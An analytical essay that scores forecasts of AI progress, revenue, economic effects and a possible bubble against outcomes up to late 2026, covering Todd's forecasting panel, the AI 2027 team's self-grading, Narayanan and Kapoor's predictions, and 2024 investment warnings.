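Forecasts of AI's capability, revenue, economic effects and a crash need separate scores, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects were, on the whole, wrong even in direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

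### Benchmarks, revenue and employment

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Several of the forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

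| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
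| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI developers | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Not yet known, perhaps too high |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Todd and most forecasters: none by now | None |

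Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, and AI was more than three years ahead of his forecast. Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure at least five months early. Their error will look larger by the end of the year, since Anthropic alone had a run rate of $81 billion in November.

Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to such a problem 21 months later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution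 by the end of 2027 at 7%. AI also achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and a finding that others underestimated AI progress supports his case. A reader of his essay, titled *The case for AGI by 2030* on the Effective Altruism Forum, had told him to give little weight to company heads' statements and look at experts and superforecasters instead. That advice would have made his forecasts on these questions worse. He also reports his own errors, including the 7%.

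The choice of questions matters more than Todd's opinions. People write forecasting questions about things that somebody already measures. This favours verifiable tasks, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters were right about GDP and employment.

Other collections of forecasts give a different impression. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on a hacking benchmark by 20 points and overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by about seven.

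AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions". Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by then. At Anthropic the share had passed 80% by May 2026, so for his own company Amodei's prediction was too early rather than badly wrong. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will make forecasters look too excited, just as a list of benchmark questions can make them look too cautious.

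Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by 2021 that found weak and inconclusive signs that people had overestimated the pace of progress. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many of the recent misses are probably this one error repeated across different benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

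Still, the record counts against the idea that hype generally led people to expect too much in 2025. Even high expectations for revenue were often too low. However, the table has no profit forecasts, and a company can beat every revenue forecast while losing money.

### Why the panel's dates for broad AI are still distant

The panel expects AI that can do nearly every desk job much later than its near-term forecasts might suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a product on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would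 agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

The word "every" makes that definition much harder to meet. Suppose AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard by 2040 in each of 100 occupations, and the chances are independent. It then has only a 37% chance of meeting it in all of them. A single occupation where AI falls short can delay the date by decades, even if AI transforms the other 99.

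Forecast dates also depend on whether the question is about what AI can do or how it is used. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines. A forecaster who expected progress in mathematics and programming to be much slower than it was could therefore still be right about 2050.

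The same panel again underestimated the pace of progress in programming. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The distant dates may be too late as well. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. A forecaster who expects to make a date earlier next year should do so now, so repeated shifts to earlier dates suggest that the original dates were too late. But nobody can use forecasting errors on FrontierMath to calculate how much too late 2050 is, because the remaining obstacles may be different in kind.

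The panel also forecast how AI's importance by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, and the results did not show a consensus for the normal technology thesis. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent, and another 35% chance that it would rank higher, with agriculture or even the rise of humans.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its own authors

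The *AI 2027* team measures how fast events are moving relative to its scenario. If progress that takes nine months in the scenario actually took twelve, the pace was 75%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace during 2025 at about 65%. In the scenario, AI reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% in August.

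Part of that rise may come from a change of method. For the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, some of which had counted against it. The result also depends on the averaging method. In February, the mean was roughly 65% when averaged over groups of predictions and 75% when averaged over individual predictions.

Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, the scenario's largest AI company had revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Valuations rose more slowly than predicted, with OpenAI reaching $500 billion about four months late.

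The political and social predictions were less accurate, as in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts. The scenario predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. AI companies are also less secure than it predicted, and its largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

Its main prediction, that AI would automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027, is not yet due. The team's expectations have changed a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Automated programming here means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

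In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now place events five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. They rely on a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

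If METR's estimate is right, it is hard to reconcile with the view that *AI 2027* predicted far too fast a pace. But METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, if the same share were due to AI, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

### The checkable claims of the 2025 essay

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities for the predictions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which makes the predictions harder to score than the panel's.

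Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events is close to failing. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* still put the best professionals slightly ahead but expected a tie within about six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots.

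Most forecasting systems are much weaker than superforecasters and the leading AI systems. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's questions that also have a market price, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than copying the price. Superforecasters beat the price by 4.7 points on the benchmark's scale, and Cassi, one of the leading AI systems, beat it by 5.7. Cassi's one-point advantage is hardly "meaningful" outperformance. But the lead that people had in 2025 has gone, and another year of similar progress would probably refute the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform them.

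Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is much stronger evidence against the prediction than winning a debate, because the donors gave up money. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this result, noting in 2025 that people often give to charity voluntarily, so a donation is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Their point is fair, but it narrows the prediction to one that few researchers could ethically test.

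*AI as Normal Technology* predicted slow adoption in high-stakes work and gradual economic effects, and both predictions have held so far. The second deserves only modest credit, since most other forecasters also expected no large effects by now. The two camps' joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, contains a better test because it has a date. It predicts that AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

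### The warnings of 2024

David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, asked in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024) how much revenue would justify the spending on AI chips. He took Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result, to $600 billion, so that the companies using the computers could earn a 50% margin. Cahn warned that investors could lose money if the revenue didn't come, but he set no date for a crash.

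Nvidia has since sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in a single quarter, so by the same formula the revenue needed is now about $1.2 trillion a year. In mid-2024 OpenAI's revenue was about $3.4 billion a year, less than 1% of Cahn's $600 billion. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about 8% of the new total. Counting only these developers, revenue has grown much larger as a share of what is needed, but the gap in dollars has nearly doubled, so both optimists and pessimists can cite Cahn's question in their favour.

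In Goldman Sachs's *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (June 2024), Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, doubted that AI would earn back about $1 trillion of planned spending. He guessed that investors' enthusiasm might fade if important uses did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months. Investors were still enthusiastic when that period ended in December 2025, but an important use had become clearer. By September 2025, the coding tool Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year. Covello's forecast about enthusiasm was therefore never properly tested, and it is still unknown whether AI will earn back the $1 trillion.

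The same publication carried two forecasts of how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected about 0.5%, and Goldman's own Joseph Briggs expected 9%. The time savings workers report already exceed Acemoglu's figure, but reported time savings don't measure output, and both forecasts run until 2034.

Warnings that AI or the companies behind it were already faltering have done badly. In *Looking Back at 2024*, Battelle (2024) gave himself a good mark for predicting that "the AI party takes a pause", citing headlines about a stalling technology and a Wall Street bubble, but progress on benchmarks was speeding up around that time. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google no longer knew how to grow. In the first half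 of 2026, revenue rose 30% from a year earlier at Meta and 23% at Google's parent company. This growth refutes Zitron's claims about the companies, though it doesn't show that their AI spending will pay off.

### Early warnings and undated ones

By 2025 the prominent warnings were more about prices and financing. Sam Altman said in August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. In December the Bank of England warned of the damage a sharp fall in share prices could do. Chinese AI shares then crashed in 2026, and American technology shares fell steeply in November. Neither Altman nor the Bank had said how far prices would fall or when, so people can choose whether to count those falls as a success for the warnings.

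A warning about a bubble isn't wrong just because prices keep rising after it. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The Nasdaq index almost quadrupled over the next three years and three months, but by October 2002 it was lower than on the day he spoke. Covello advised clients to keep their shares in AI's suppliers because bubbles can take a long time to burst.

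Continued growth is some evidence against a bubble. Suppose an investor thinks a bubble and a sound boom are equally likely, and that the chance of a crash in any given year is 30% in a bubble and 5% in a sound boom. After two years without a crash, the investor should lower the probability of a bubble from 50% to 35%, and after five years to about 18%. Someone who warns of a bubble without ever saying how likely a crash is in any given year avoids this loss of credibility.

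An undated warning can also come true by luck. Even a sound market with a 5% chance of a crash each year has a 64% chance of at least one crash in twenty years. Vaguer warnings are even harder to prove wrong. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes the industry as having "bubble-like characteristics", which predicts no specific event, so neither a crash nor another decade of growth would contradict it.

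Michael Burry's accusation about chip lifetimes is easier to check because he named an amount and a period that ends in 2028. Even if prices keep rising until then, the hyperscalers' equipment retirements and write-downs will help show whether he was right.
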